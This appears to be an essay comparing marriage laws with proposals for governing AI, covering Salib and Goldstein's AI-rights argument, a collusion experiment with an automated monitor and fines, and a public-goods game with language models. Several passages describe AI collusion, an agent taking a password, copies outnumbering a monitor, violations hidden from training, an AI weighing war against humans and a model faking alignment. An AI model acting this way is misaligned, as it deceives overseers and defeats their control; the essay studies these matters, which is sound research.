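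Threatening the system with punishment does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A man with no prospect of marrying is in a similar position. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to make peace better for AI systems by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations, which are not people either, already have these rights. A system could then trade its work for computing time to use for its own goals.

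They don't think a simple right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and it would mostly benefit one side at the other's expense. Each trade, however, can leave both sides better off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trade raises the payoff from peace to 6,000 each, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000. Each side then does better by staying peaceful if the other does, though attacking is still the better response to an attack. Each side should trade if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade were worth 10,000 each, 17 per cent would be enough. The right to trade does not guarantee peace, but it means each side can choose peace with less confidence that the other will too.

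Another of their examples shows why the losing side's share matters. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. By the same reasoning, an AI whose peaceful share was 10 per cent should fight if its chance of winning was above 12.5 per cent, and an AI with no share should fight if it had any chance of winning.

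Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs in their model matters, not the exact numbers, and they concede that a different order would produce a different game. They also treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Their proposal is meant for systems that have some chance of escaping human control, and they put existing systems in a weaker class that people can switch off.

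The idea could still be useful on a smaller scale. In the password example, the impossible task was the dangerous one because the agent had no acceptable way to fail. If an honest report that the task could not be done earned 60 per cent of full credit, taking the password would be worthwhile only if the risk of detection was below a third. The monitor would then no longer need to catch nearly every attempt. Trying this would not require giving the agent legal rights.

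This remedy conflicts with the first because a cap keeps resources away from AI systems, while Salib and Goldstein would let systems accumulate them. A limit on wives avoids this conflict because poor men can marry the women whom rich men give up. Salib and Goldstein reply with a judgement about systems that do not exist yet: rights would make little difference to systems too weak to threaten anyone or too strong to stop, and for systems in between, rights would prevent conflict more often than cause it.

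### Enforcement by third parties

A man who wants a second wife usually needs the cooperation of other people, such as her parents, a priest or a judge. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2012 article by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast that analyses law as a coordination game. In this analysis, law works partly by letting people know how everyone else will respond to a given act. Enforcement is easier when each enforcer expects the others to join in.

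A companion paper to the one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), applies third-party enforcement to agents. Its rules are in a public file outside the agents, so a regulator can read them without access to the company's model. One program, the Oracle, checks the agents' actions and messages for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalty the file prescribes.

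In theory, the penalties work if the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a firm earns 600 a round if it colludes with its rival and 500 if it competes, a gain of 100 from collusion. A fine of 35 per cent of the 600 is 210, so the chance of a fine must be at least 48 per cent to cancel the gain. The chance must be at least 22 per cent for a fine of 75 per cent, and 17 per cent for a fine of the whole 600.

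Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulated market with two products and two firms, each run by a language model. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make. Firms in this market can make more money by dividing it so that each dominates one product. The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a rule with warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and a firm that stopped colluding could regain good standing.

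| | No rule | Written ban | Rule with sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with only mild collusion | 11% | 11% | 48% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat alone rarely stopped the firms from breaking the rules. The Controller issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The agents seem to have adjusted after they were caught, or to have accepted some fines as a cost of business.

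The size of the effect should be treated with some caution, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework. They chose its settings partly for how well those settings reduced severe collusion in earlier trials, although they fixed them before the final runs. The agents that faced sanctions also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions and not from the fines. The Oracle looked for the same signs of a divided market that the researchers used to score collusion, and an agent could learn to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but that figure includes the fines, so the market itself may have changed less than the collusion scores did.

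The firms in the experiment were trying to maximise profit, so a fine worked directly against their goal. An agent with a different goal might ignore a fine, just as a limit on wives would have little effect on a man who didn't want to marry.

In that market a separate program did the punishing at no cost to the firms, but in human communities neighbours often have to do it themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models would pay to enforce a rule. Seven agents played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. When all seven shared a pot, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gave, although everyone did better if everyone gave.

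Each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or take three away.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans in the original study | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
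| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human players with almost no punishment. o1-mini, which the researchers class as a reasoning model, contributed little and mostly stayed out of the group where others could punish it. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its highest setting, averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Its contributions should have brought earnings to about 47.5, so sanctions must have reduced each agent's earnings by more than 10 tokens a round. The o3-mini and o1-preview results each come from a single run, and all these models are now old.

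The agents could leave the group with sanctions whenever they liked, so the study shows more about which models choose to live under a rule than about how the rule affects them. A marriage law matters most for the men who would opt out if they could. A test closer to imposed monogamy would put o1-mini in a group with sanctions and not let it leave.

### Why the strongest would comply

In Lagerlöf's model of monogamy, a rich elite limits how many wives its members take because it fears a revolt. Salib and Goldstein expect a powerful AI system to have similar reasons to respect human rights. Even if it would probably win a war, it could lose, and the fighting would destroy part of what it wanted and end the chance to trade with humans.

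Trade can benefit both sides even if an AI is better than humans at everything. Suppose an AI can repair a server in an hour, but could spend that hour on research worth 1,000 to it. A human needs ten hours for the repair and will do it for anything above 200. At any price between 200 and 1,000, both gain. If the AI's research becomes twice as valuable, it can pay up to 2,000, so the human's help becomes worth more to the AI as its ability grows.

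The argument fails if the human uses up something the AI needs more. If the energy that supports a worker for those ten hours could run the AI for two, the AI gives up two hours of research to save one. The argument also fails for an AI so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept both limits. The history of marriage suggests the second limit could matter, since the largest harems belonged to rulers of early empires whose armies protected them from revolt.

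For now, the company that owns an AI system is usually the strongest party. It gains from switching off an unsatisfactory system, while other people bear much of the risk if the system fights back. Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies will give bank accounts to their less aligned systems unless the law requires it. Developers therefore need a reason to accept any AI rule, and the AI needs a reason to obey it. Similarly, powerful men had to accept a limit on how many wives they could have, and historians still disagree about why they did.

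### Where the comparison breaks down

None of the AI works cited above bases its proposals on marriage rules. Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems with states and corporations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues draw on research into cartels and on earlier software that kept rules separate from the agents they governed. The parallels with marriage depend on the reasoning behind them, and some of them fail.

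Most men are of roughly similar strength, so ten neighbours can stop one bigamist. But AI agents could come to act faster than any human enforcer, and a program strong enough to police them might share their faults. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a warning that systems that oversee agents could themselves collude. The Oracle in their market avoided this because it was a simple program with fixed thresholds, but agents can learn and evade fixed thresholds more easily.

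People also obey rules that nobody enforces. Settlers took monogamy to places with plenty of land, and norms from Australia's convict period seem to have outlasted the shortage of women that produced them. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues that rules for agents must rely entirely on formal penalties, because nobody can assume that an AI has reliably absorbed a norm. That seems too strong, given how well Llama cooperated with hardly any punishment. Training can evidently produce cooperative behaviour, but not dependably. OpenAI's GPT-4o never gave five tokens or fewer, but its o1-mini did so most of the time.

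Unlike a man who dies in a raid, an AI agent that is deleted can have surviving copies. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of attempts to break a rule. A single attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, but if 20 copies each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals that can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker. Deleting the 18 copies likely to be caught would then do that decision-maker little harm. A cap on each agent would be equally weak, because making more copies would raise the total. To work, the cap and the penalty would have to cover all the copies together, which marriage law never had to do because men can't be copied.

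Punishment may also change an agent in a way that it does not change a man. A fine imposed during use does not alter the model, apart from what it records in its notes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest using sanctions as feedback in training, which does alter the model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of its runs and the monitor detects 60 per cent of those violations. Training that penalised only the detected violations could eliminate them and leave the model breaking the rule, undetected, in 4 per cent of its runs.

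There is some experimental evidence of this kind of concealment. Salib and Goldstein describe a version of Claude that its developer, Anthropic, had deliberately misaligned, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its tests. Men also hide affairs, but husbands, unlike AI models, are not retrained on a record of which violations were discovered.

### If the evidence on monogamy is weak

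The census records show little sign that polygyny generally leaves large numbers of men single, and the widest cross-cultural comparison supports inheritance over social peace as the explanation for monogamy. If these doubts are justified, monogamy is weak evidence that limiting what any one competitor wins can calm a whole society. It also gives little reason to expect good AI rules to spread just because the companies or countries that adopt them do better than their rivals.

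The point about payoffs still holds if the inheritance theory is right, because that theory relies on payoffs too. Under both theories, the limit must also suit at least some of the people with the power to break it. Designers of AI rules should therefore ask what the strongest party gains from complying, whichever theory is right.

The case for limits, penalties and an acceptable way to fail follows from the reasoning about useful means, so it does not need support from marriage. Researchers can also test it on agents much more cleanly than anyone can test a marriage law, because the same model can play the same game hundreds of times with and without a fine. A good next experiment would separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices that came with them, and give some agents credit for honestly reporting failure. It would also use a second monitor, with no part in the penalties,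 to count the violations that the first one missed.
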